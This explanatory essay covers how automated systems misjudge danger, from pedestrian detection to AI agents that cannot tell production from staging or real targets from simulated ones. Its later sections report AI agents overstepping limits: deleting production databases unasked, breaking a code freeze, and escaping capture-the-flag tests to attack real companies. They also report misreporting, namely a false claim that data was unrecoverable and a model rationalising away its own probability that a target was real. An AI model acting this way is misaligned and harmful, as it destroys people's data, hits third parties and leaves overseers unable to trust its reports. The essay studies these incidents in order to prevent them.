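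Automatic braking still does more good than harm in ordinary cars, at least by day. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reports in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that systems that brake for pedestrians reduce pedestrian crashes by 27%. But they make almost no difference on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

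### Why confidence is a poor measure of danger

A detector's confidence score is not enough to decide how cautious a machine should be, because it is at best the probability that a label is correct. Danger also depends on how close the object is, where it is going and what a collision would do to it. A person standing right in front of a robot is easy to recognise, so the score can be highest when a collision is imminent.

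In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026) found this pattern with two robots. A four-legged robot carried a camera, and a small robot car relied on its images. An AI model identified the objects in each image, and software drew a safety margin around them. A separate program then blocked any movement that might take a robot into a margin.

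Among 973 detections, people had the highest average confidence, 0.870, at an average distance of 0.91 metres. Cabinets had the lowest, 0.613, at 1.00 metre. Chairs averaged 0.842 at more than 3 metres. If the safety margin had simply shrunk as confidence rose, people would have had the smallest margin, even though they were closest and the only ones that could be hurt.

It makes some sense to give uncertain detections a larger margin, since low confidence often means a poor view, which also makes an object's edges uncertain. But a camera may correctly recognise a person with high confidence and still misjudge where they are standing, for example because the viewing angle is shallow or something hides part of them. Dwedar and colleagues therefore calculated the margin from both confidence and several sources of error, including errors in position and communication.

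Of the 973 detections, 89 (9.1%) had no usable confidence score. The software kept them and assigned them the maximum uncertainty, because deleting them would have removed real obstacles from the robots' map. A program that treated a missing score as zero would have dropped all of them at any cut-off.

Confidence accounted for about 9% of the variation in the system's risk score, while distance to the nearest object accounted for 37%. Distance may have been one of the inputs to that score, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the average confidence figures. The test lasted only 65 seconds and took place in one laboratory. In one of its four scenarios, the robot tracked a person at close range on purpose, which partly explains why people were so near.

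The caution had a cost. In an office with no moving obstacles, the software still withheld movement in 43.6% of its decisions.

### Who detectors miss most

Detectors tend to give low scores to people who are small, partly hidden or unlike those in the training images, so a cut-off is more likely to remove them. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images in which people had labelled pedestrians by apparent age. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. At night the figures rose to 63.2% and 37.7%, although the one image collection taken entirely at night contained only 68 children.

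A better detector could still have a wider gap between its miss rates for children and adults. The detector with the most misses overlooked 44.7% of adults and 61.3% of children. One of the best overlooked 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children, five times the adult rate. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the image. Differences by skin tone were small on average. The detectors missed men and women about equally often by day, but at night they missed women 3.4 percentage points more often.

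These figures are for single images, and a car takes many as it approaches. Misses tend to come in runs, because images taken a fraction of a second apart show nearly the same pose in nearly the same light. A child who is hard to detect may therefore stay undetected until the car is close. If misses were independent, a detector that missed a child in 44% of images would miss the same child in ten consecutive images less than once in 3,000 times, but runs of misses make this more likely.

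Detectors also miss people more often in some postures than in others. With a cut-off of 0.25, the eight detectors that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested missed an average of 22.5% of pedestrians. They missed people seen from the side 6.3 percentage points more often than people seen from behind, and 3.0 points more often than people seen from the front. This is worrying because someone crossing the road usually appears side-on to an approaching car. They missed people standing with their legs together 6.8 points more often than people with their legs apart or bent.

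Hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 points, compared with 4.7 points for hiding part of the head. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car is therefore especially easy to miss. The best detector missed only 5.6% of people overall at this cut-off and had much smaller differences between groups. The study did not look separately at people lying down or crouching.

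Less is known about wheelchair users, because the main driving datasets label all pedestrians alike and so can't be used to calculate a separate miss rate. Liu and colleagues trained seven detectors on their own footage, which they labeled for mobility aids. They measured average precision, a score that is higher when a detector finds more people and makes fewer false reports. One of the best detectors scored 88.9% for people propelling their own wheelchairs, 66.2% for pedestrians without aids and only 16.2% for people with canes.

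The low score for canes is less alarming than it looks because the detectors often confused cane users with other pedestrians, and a car that makes this mistake has still detected a person. The same detector also scored only 39.5% for people pushing empty wheelchairs, who, like the woman in Tempe, are walking with a wheeled object.

The wheelchair result suggests that training on the right images helps, but it does not show how often a detector trained without such images would miss wheelchair users altogether. The volunteers were graduate students who did not normally use mobility aids, and a fixed camera on a pole filmed them, so the scores may not carry over to real users seen from a moving car.

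### Clothing and deliberate deception

Clothing that makes people easier for drivers to see can make them harder for a car to detect. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 cars towards a moving dummy at 25 mph, and the cars hit it in 59% of 167 trials. The Subaru hit it once, while the Honda and the Mazda hit it in more than 80% of their trials.

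Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, even under the recommended street lighting. When the dummy wore plain black clothes under the same lighting, the Honda cut its speed by 39% and the Mazda by 84%. Drivers recognise such strips quickly because the strips move in the pattern of a walking person. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have processed the strips as separate pieces instead of one human form.

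They left open whether the brightly coloured safety clothing that road workers wear would cause the same problem. AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), from the American motoring organisation, tested such clothing on four newer cars. By day the cars avoided the dummy 95% of the time. At night the clothing's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete failure to detect the dummy. Overall, night-time avoidance had improved from 0% in AAA's 2019 tests to 60%, but detection in the dark still depends heavily on what the pedestrian is wearing. This may be partly because manufacturers can tune their systems to the clothes that standard test dummies usually wear.

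People can also fool detectors on purpose. Researchers have made printed patterns that cause a detector to overlook the person wearing or holding them. Li and colleagues mention a related project, DeepBillboard, which generates roadside billboards intended to cause steering errors in self-driving cars. A pattern designed for one detector often works less well on another, and printed patterns have little effect on radar or lidar. But extra sensors help only if the car will brake when just one of them detects a person, because if the camera must confirm every detection, fooling the camera is enough.

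These patterns would be much less useful if cars braked for any solid object in their path, whatever its label. Safety light curtains already protect factory workers this way, stopping a machine when anything breaks a beam. On a road, the same rule would make cars stop for cardboard boxes and blowing plastic bags, which would put the traffic behind them at risk.

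## Telling whether a computer system is live

A production database and its staging copy can look the same however closely an agent examines them, because they run the same software and often hold similar records. This differs from telling a pedestrian from a bin bag, which a car can do once it is close enough. Customers depend on only the production database, but there may be no sign of this inside the database.

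### How agents confuse production with staging

A program finds its database through a connection string, a line of text with the database's address and usually a password. Developers normally keep this string outside the code, in a named setting, so the same code can run in development and production. On Replit, a service for building apps with an AI agent, the setting is called DATABASE_URL in both. According to Replit's documentation, it points to the development database in the workspace where the agent writes code, and to the production database in the published app. The same script for deleting old records is therefore harmless in the workspace but destructive in the published app.

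Sometimes two environments share credentials. Under an older Replit system, copying an app also copied its database connection string, so anyone experimenting with the copy was working on the original's data. Replit shut down these shared databases in June 2026.

Names can mislead in either direction. The setting REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT has the value "production" even in a developer's workspace, because it describes Replit's own platform and not the app. An agent that relied on it would raise false alarms. The forum post *Accidental prisma migrate reset on production DB* describes the opposite mistake, made by a customer of the hosting company Railway in April 2026. The customer had just set up a demo database, copied what looked like its address and ran a command that wipes a database. The address belonged to the production database, which was named "railway", so nothing in the name showed that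 it was live.

Agents can also misjudge whether files are in use. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

A command can also affect more than its label suggests. A credential meant for one small job may work on everything in an account, and a command that sounds like a comparison may erase a database. Such a credential contributed to a deletion in April 2026, and such a command contributed to another that July.

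### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day.

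The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that holds a database's files. To do this it needed an API token, a string that works as a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains and did not know it could do anything else.

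In fact the token gave access to everything in the account. The agent used it to send a single deletion request to Railway, which hosted the database. The request identified the volume only by a code beginning "3d2c42fb", which did not show whether it belonged to staging or production. Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action even if that reason played no part in it. The agent's claim that it didn't check is easier to believe than its claim that it guessed, since neither Crane nor Railway mentions any attempt to inspect the volume first.

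Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, so those disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could reach was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane confirmed on Monday the lost data was back. Earlier articles, such as Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, still describe months of data as gone.

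Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that the token had account-wide access, and that the deletion took effect immediately with no way to undo it. Abdelwahab adds that the backups had only appeared to be unavailable and that Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters, but doesn't specify which copy the recovered data came from. Crane is the only source for the staging task, the mismatched credential, the token's original purpose, the nine seconds and the agent's explanation.

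Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit one to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make this choice obvious. These limits might not have helped, because managing the domains of a live service probably requires access to production, and a token with that access could still delete a volume there. To prevent that, Railway would have to limit tokens by type of operation, which is one of the changes Crane asks for.

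### Two other deletions

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a production database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software companies. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent was under a code freeze, a period when no changes are allowed, and had received eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and Replit had no way to enforce it. The preview and live versions of the app also shared one database, so there was no separate development copy for the agent to confuse with the live one.

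Fortune reports that the agent also told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that he could not restore the data, but he then restored it. Replit's chief executive publicly confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data. The number of warnings and the agent's false statement about recovery come from Lemkin's account.

The third case is a migration, meaning a change to a database's structure. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates it to 28 July 2026. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's production database and let it fix problems on its own. The agent ran "migrate diff", a command from the database management tool Prisma. A "diff" is normally a comparison that changes nothing.

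Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* on Prisma's own blog, explains how an agent's configuration error destroyed production data. To plan a migration, older versions of Prisma replay all earlier migrations in a disposable "shadow" database, which they wipe at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The agent had entered the production database's address as the shadow database's, so Prisma wiped the production database.

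Antipov (2026) writes in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, a Russian news report, that the reset affected all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables vanished because the old migrations Prisma replayed did not contain them. The agent itself reported the damage, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. All these details come from the developer's Reddit post.

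This agent may have known that the database was live, since the developer had connected it to that database. Its only mistake would then have been about what the command would do. At PocketOS, if the agent's explanation is right, it was wrong about which environment the deletion would affect. At SaaStr, the freeze covered every change, so the agent should have stopped regardless of what it knew about the database.

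### Ranking the evidence

An agent first has to work out which systems its command will change, including any named only in an option, as the shadow database was. It can then gather evidence about whether each one is live. The table lists the kinds of evidence, starting with the easiest to get wrong. This order is a judgement about how each kind fails, and a company with strict naming rules or careless labelling might need a different one.

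| Evidence | What it shows | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Name | What someone once intended the system to be | The system's use may have changed since |
| Configuration file | Which database a program should use | The file may be old, or another copy may have a different value |
| Address | Where the command will go | Two different addresses can lead to the same database |
| Recent traffic | Whether anyone is using the system now | Tests create traffic too, and live systems have quiet periods |
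| Attached services | Which programs would lose their data | A program that connects once a month may not appear |
| Owner's label | How the owner wants others to treat the system | The owner may forget to add or update it |

Configuration files are dangerous because agents tend to use them without checking which system they point to. Madden describes an agent that was asked to add one field and deleted 87 tables, because the configuration file contained the production database's address.

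Replit recommends comparing the address that the published app uses with the address of the production database. The two addresses only have to match in part, because one form has an extra ending. An agent that compared the full addresses could mistake a live database for a different one.

Replit also suggests looking in the database for something recently created in the live app, such as a new order. This is a good probe (a check that reveals what something is without changing it) because Replit opens production data in read-only mode. Finding the order shows that the database is live, but not finding one is much weaker evidence that it isn't, since the app may have had no orders that day.

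The host's list of attached services is more reliable during quiet periods, because it shows what depends on a system even when nobody is using it. A label from the owner is even better if the agent cannot edit it. Such a label can also settle questions that observation cannot, such as whether to protect a copy of customer data that no service uses. But many owners never label anything, so a missing label is not permission to delete.

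Showing that a system is live is generally easier than showing that it isn't, because one real order is enough to show that it is live, while showing that it isn't requires ruling out every possible user. The best evidence that something is safe to delete may be its history. For example, if an agent created a volume earlier in the same task, and the volume's code matches the one in the creation record, it is unlikely that anyone else depends on it.

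### An invented example

Suppose a company has 100,000 volumes, of which 20% are live, and an agent wants to delete one to save money. The volume has "staging" in its name, as do 30% of the live volumes and 90% of the others. So 6,000 live volumes and 72,000 others have "staging" in their names, and the chance that this one is live falls from 20% to 6,000/78,000, or about 8%.

If deleting a live volume does 1,000 times as much harm as a correct deletion does good, an agent should delete a volume only if the chance that it is live is below about 0.1%. An agent that deleted the volume because of its name would be accepting nearly 80 times that risk.

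Now suppose the agent runs a probe, such as asking the host which services use the volume. The probe is wrong once in 1,000 times, whether the volume is live or not. If the agent probed all 78,000 volumes, the probe would report 71,934 as not live, and 6 of those would actually be live. The chance that a volume reported as not live is in fact live is therefore 6/71,934, or about 0.008%, so the agent can delete it. If the probe reports that the volume is live, the chance rises to about 99% and the agent should leave it alone.

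The name hardly matters here, because the probe alone would have cut the chance from 20% to about 0.025%, which is also below the threshold. An agent that used the probe would wrongly keep only 72 of the 72,000 unneeded volumes, whereas one that refused to delete anything would keep them all.

The calculation assumes that the probe's mistakes are unrelated to the volume's name. If the probe reads a setting that someone filled in by copying the name, it might clear 2% of the live volumes called "staging". That would be 120 volumes, and the chance that a cleared volume is live would be about 0.17%, which is too high.

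### SafeCommit

An agent will rarely have such exact figures. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proposes a rule that does not require a probability for each possibility. Under this rule, the agent may act only if the action is safe in every "world", or possible state of affairs, that is still plausible.

Their example is an agent that has to delete temporary files and email someone to confirm it. Its memory lists a folder as disposable and an email address as correct, but either record may be out of date. There are three possible cases. In the first, the agent's memory is right and both actions are safe. In the second, the folder now holds shared results, so deleting it would be a mistake. In the third, the email address is wrong, so sending the message would be a mistake.

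Neither action is safe in all three worlds, so the agent first looks for probes that would rule out the worlds where an action is unsafe. Checking who owns the folder and whether it now links elsewhere can make deletion safe, and looking up the address in a directory can make sending the email safe. Asking the user "are you sure?" might not settle either question. If no probe is worth running, the agent waits, refers the decision to someone else or gives up.

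To decide which worlds are plausible, the software scores each one by how badly it fits the evidence and discards those above a cut-off. It sets the cut-off using past cases in which the truth is known. For a target risk α of 5%, the true world must survive in at least 95% of cases. If it survives, the agent can only choose an action that is safe in it, so

P(unsafe action) ≤ α.

This assumes that new cases resemble past ones and that the list includes the true world. If the true world is missing from the list with probability β, the limit rises to α + β.

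Akewar and Ranjan tested the rule with a 5% target in ten simulation runs of 4,000 cases each. The agent's records could be old, contradictory, planted by an attacker or out of date about its permissions.

| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best-fitting world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Hold back when the best worlds fit about equally well | 19.2% | 48.1% | 32.7% |
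| Up to one random probe, then act on the best-fitting world | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |
| SafeCommit without probes | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| SafeCommit with up to two probes | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

Without probes, SafeCommit was about as safe as with them but took no action in more than half the cases, so most of its usefulness comes from gathering evidence. With only one probe allowed, it completed 95.1% of tasks, almost the same as the random-probe method, but acted unsafely about half as often. The remaining cases were split about evenly between taking no action and acting unsafely.

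The simulation was much easier than real work. Each case had only three to six possible worlds, and no language model had to list them. The probes were always right, and the software had exact information about which actions were safe in each world. When Akewar and Ranjan left the true world off the list in about 10% of cases, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 2.6% to 10.1%. An agent that never considers that a volume might belong to production has the same problem, which better calibration won't fix.

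The error rates are also too high for very harmful actions. With a 1% target, the strictest in the test, 0.6% of cases still ended in an unsafe action. If each unsafe action did 1,000 times as much harm as a completed task did good, the agent would do more harm than good. The guarantee covers only one decision at a time. An agent that made 100 independent decisions, each with a 0.6% chance of an unsafe action, would have about a 45% chance of at least one.

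### Protections that don't rely on the agent

Some protections work even if nobody recognises the mistake before it happens, unlike approval prompts, automatic action checks or training against destructive actions. The simplest is to give the agent separate credentials that do not work on production. After the SaaStr deletion, Replit gave published apps their own production databases and barred its agent from changing them. The agent can still investigate problems by reading live data through a read-only copy.

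The separation between the development and production databases is incomplete, because Replit applies structural changes from one to the other when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but a user who renames a column and fails to confirm the new name will lose the column's data. Another drawback of the separation is that the agent cannot repair live data, so a person has to do it by hand.

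Isolation can fail in a similar way. Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026) introduced sandboxes, separate virtual machines where coding agents can work. Users can connect a sandbox to the private network that contains their existing databases, and whether this is safe then depends on which credentials the agent can find. Madden accepts that no tool can stop a program that has production credentials from using them.

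The newest version of Prisma stores a marker in each database that records the current version of its structure, and each migration specifies the version it starts from. If the two differ, Prisma does not run the migration. This stops many migrations sent to the wrong database, but one meant for staging would still run on production if both were at the same version.

A deletion lock makes every request to delete a system fail until someone turns the lock off. It would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, provided that the token could not also remove the lock. Unlocking should therefore require a credential that the agent cannot reach. Otherwise an agent may remove the lock to complete the deletion, much as Madden describes agents following error messages that name the option for overriding a warning. A lock on a volume also does not stop a command that empties the tables inside it.

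Delayed deletion makes a system unavailable at once but keeps its data for a while. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway allowed 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website, but deletions made by a program were immediate. It now allows 48 hours for both. Replit keeps removed production databases for seven days. Like a tested backup, this raises the action threshold, but the delay has to be long enough for someone to notice the loss. Crane noticed his quickly, but if a system is deleted on a Friday afternoon and nobody notices, a 48-hour window will close on Sunday. Longer delays cost more in storage and keep data that someone may have had good reason to erase.

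Delayed deletion would not have helped in the July 2026 case, because the database still existed and only its contents were gone. Restoring them requires a backup or point-in-time recovery, which returns a database to its state at a chosen moment. Railway began offering point-in-time recovery for MySQL databases as a preview in September 2026.

Backups help only if the same mistake cannot destroy them too, so they need to be stored where the agent's credentials do not work. Relying on the host's own emergency copies is risky. In a later case, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway to recover a deleted database. According to a reply on the company's forum, Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups. The customer objected that, after the PocketOS deletion, Railway had described keeping offsite copies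 of everyone's data.

Owners also need to test that their backups work. In 2017, GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, lost its production database while an engineer was trying to clear a secondary database server. Tokar (2026), in *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis*, recounts that several of GitLab's backup systems were unusable and that it recovered using a staging snapshot from six hours earlier. An agent deleting old staging copies that day could have been right that no customer was using the snapshot and still have deleted GitLab's best remaining copy.

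## Claims and beliefs that the target is not real

Developers test how well AI models can break into computers by having them attack invented companies on closed networks. An agent in such a test may have to work out whether the company exists at all, not just which of its databases is live. Attacking an invented company harms nobody, so an agent that is convinced its target is invented has no reason to hold back. If that belief is wrong, everything the agent does next will probably be wrong too, because each later step depends on it.

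Nobody can see a model's beliefs directly. Researchers can read the reasoning it writes before each action and the answers it gives when questioned, but these may not show what caused its actions. The same is true of the PocketOS agent's explanation.

### How an agent comes to believe it

The operator (the person or company running the agent) is sometimes mistaken. An operator who says that a network is closed is usually right, so the agent has good reason to trust the statement, but it will trust the rare wrong statement just as much.

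An attacker who wants an agent to damage a live system can deliberately describe it as a test copy in a file or web page that the agent will read. A language model receives both this content and its operator's instructions as text, so a stranger's note may look much like an instruction from the operator. Unlike someone making an honest mistake, an attacker chooses the system where a false claim will do the most damage.

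An agent can also conclude on its own that the target is not real, by taking a quick reply, a missing file or an odd date as a sign that somebody staged the situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) suggests that models may assume a simulation whenever they are unsure because they do much of their training on simulated websites and programs.

These causes can combine. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the company's own mistaken statement seems to have led the models to believe that the targets were not real, and the models' reasoning sustained that belief.

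### Exercises that reached real companies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the records of its own security tests and reported on 30 July that six of 141,006 runs had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

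All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environment. Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The instructions also didn't limit where a model could look for the flag.

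In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of records that its first search had missed.

| Model | How it came to attack real systems | What it took them to be | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | A real company taking part in the exercise | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
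| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of software | Parts of a simulated internet | Its time ran out while it was preparing another package |
| An internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours, so it searched nearby addresses | Other competitors' targets in a sealed copy of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for ending the task did not work | Parts of the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |

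Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. It reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, and in one run it deleted a user's account. Mythos 5's package was public for less than an hour, but 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the firm's live database.

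### Why Anthropic changed its reading

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developers intend. Its models had been told that they had no internet access and had concluded, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three it had then examined, stopped once it recognised a real company.

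The July report already contained evidence that didn't fit this reading well. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company's system was real but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because it did not recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the security of its connections. It also took the date on the computers, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the scene.

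By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed two alignment problems alongside the operational one. The September assessment called them biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify an action) and recklessness (persisting with a task even when this could cause harm).

The main reason for the change was that Anthropic had originally accepted what the models wrote as a record of what they believed. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. By then it had changed the evidence shown to the models to see whether their actions changed too. Evidence that the targets were real mostly changed only what Mythos 5 wrote. If the model had attacked only because it thought the targets were fictional, that evidence should have weakened both the belief and the attack.

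The two readings are compatible, and Anthropic still thinks none of this would have happened on a properly sealed network. The open connection explains how the models could reach real companies, but not why they continued despite so many signs that the companies were real.

### The experiments on Mythos 5

Anthropic restarted the model from chosen points in the record of its run, sometimes after editing the record, and watched what it did next. In longer replays, another Claude model simulated the results of its actions. A language model did most of the grading, and Anthropic could not check every grade by hand, so it trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. Each replay starts partway through a run, so the model may be continuing misconduct already in the record. All of these results come from one run of one model.

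In one experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of its reasoning steps. It treated the evidence as simulated in 72% and did not address the question in 27%. The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody had asked Mythos 5 the question during the run, but even among the steps that addressed it, fewer than 2% clearly described the evidence as real.

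The gap does not prove bias on its own. Mythos 5's operator had told it there was no internet access, and test builders add realistic details on purpose, so it had some reason to discount a clue that a fresh copy would accept. But that reason should carry less weight as clues accumulate, and Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in which it could have encountered them. Suppose a model starts with a 0.1% chance that the internet is real, and each independent clue is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten such clues, the chance is about 51%.

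Mythos 5's stated belief moved the other way. At many points in the record, Anthropic asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it said they might in about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It rose to about 30% late in the run, after software had replaced the long record with a summary for the second time. The share had fallen after the first summary, so shortening the record does not have a consistent effect.

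Answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of answers to a question described as a private note. It admitted harm slightly less often just after a dangerous action than after a harmless one, 13% against 17%, but that difference is too small to be strong evidence.

Adding evidence that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote far more than what it did. Just before the model committed to its plan, Anthropic edited the latest tool output to make the internet look more real, for instance by including genuine certificate details. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, about the same as with no added evidence or with evidence of a simulation. In one replay it wrote that it was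 "proceeding regardless". Each replay covered only five turns of reasoning and action, so the model might have stopped later in some of them.

**An unambiguous statement** worked better. When Anthropic added a line to the tool output stating that the machine was a live host on the public internet and not a copy, Mythos 5 never continued along its original route to publishing the package. But in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

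Plain words could stop the model, which is encouraging, but the line removed all the doubt that an agent normally has to deal with. A company attacked by mistake will not usually tell the agent that it is real.

Reminding the model of the task's limits worked well only when the reminder was recent. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when it read this message immediately before its next action, 55% with one turn in between, 45% with two and 40% with three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The message was still true three turns later, so the model's own continued activity seems to have outweighed it. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents.

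This suggests that software should repeat an agent's limits right before each risky action, instead of stating them once at the start of a task that lasts for hours. Anthropic did not test repeated reminders, though, and they might lose their effect.

### A probability that never reached the decision

In one follow-up, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real and not part of the exercise. It answered 5%. The questioner then asked why it was going ahead, given that it had said it would not take the step if the target were real.

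Mythos 5 replied that the 5% had been "a lazy hedge" and that the true figure was 1% to 2% or less. Nothing about the target had changed between the two answers. The model had already decided to continue, and it lowered the probability to fit that decision.

The lower figure is also a weak justification for continuing. Continuing at a 5% chance that the target is real makes sense only if harming a real company is less than 19 times as bad as giving up the exercise. At 1%, the limit is still only 99 times. Mythos 5 did not compare the two harms.

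Its better argument was that the immediate step was only to register a throwaway account, and it promised to stop if it met what looked like a genuine identity check. Taking a harmless step while in doubt can be sensible if the agent really does stop. Mythos 5 made no such promise in the original run, but it faced a similar test when it needed a phone number to register an email address. It spent much of the next few hundred actions trying to get one.

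The exchange was fairly typical. Anthropic challenged Mythos 5 in the same way whenever it had admitted some chance of real harm. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%.

Asking a model for a probability therefore isn't enough to make it act on that probability. Separate software, like Derner's for robot instructions, could apply the threshold instead, so that the model could not revise its estimate in response to the result.

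Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading. It also used tools that try to translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of 234 actions where the written reasoning called the environment simulated, one tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down.

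A similar search found signs of rationalisation in 103 of the model's 2,430 answers. But a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may just summarise the answer, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

### A model that checked and still got it wrong

Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its internet was real, so its error looks partly like carelessness. The internal research model tested this at length and still reached the wrong answer.

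Some of the model's evidence did point to a simulation. A well-known public storage folder was missing, and some replies came back implausibly fast. But a fresh copy of the model judged 66% of the evidence to be real, while the model had described only 31% that way during its investigation. When Anthropic replayed the investigation, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that the internet was simulated.

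When asked afterwards whether its reasoning had been biased, the model always conceded that it had been, at least partly. In 28% of its answers, it also changed its mind and decided that the environment was real. Direct questioning thus helped the model notice some of what it had missed in its own investigation.

The model's eventual decision to stop, which had reassured Anthropic in July, turned out to be partly luck. When Anthropic restarted the model at the moment it had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It never did so when a fictional company's name replaced the real one, so the evidence that the company was real had a small effect.

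If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

When Anthropic began the model's next piece of reasoning with a sentence saying that the company was real, the model backed off in every replay. A neutral opening raised the rate of backing off to only 14%.

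In another test, Anthropic showed the model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The model interpreted this correctly and attacked none of the targets, but in every replay it then started looking for another target that might be simulated. The search itself is risky, because a model that keeps looking for a permissible target will eventually find a real one that looks permissible. Offering the model a way to end the task without penalty made it much more likely to quit.

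### A model that knew its target was real

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It described the company's website as real and its users as real people, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the test network and had the right name. It should have questioned whether it had permission to target the company.

Anthropic's replays support this account. With the record unedited, Opus 4.7 went on to interact with the company's system in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record that showed the business was several years old left the rate almost unchanged, at about 67%, as one would expect since the model already accepted that the company was real.

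When one of the company's own pages displayed a notice forbidding access, the figure fell to about 23%. Nearly all of the remaining activity was reading, and the model made changes, ran scans or tried to get past a login in only about 2% of replays. When the operator directly forbade access, the model stopped altogether.

Without such a notice, the model questioned who owned the system, or whether it had authorisation, in only 1.5% of replays. When asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, it answered every time that the authorisation did not cover such a system.

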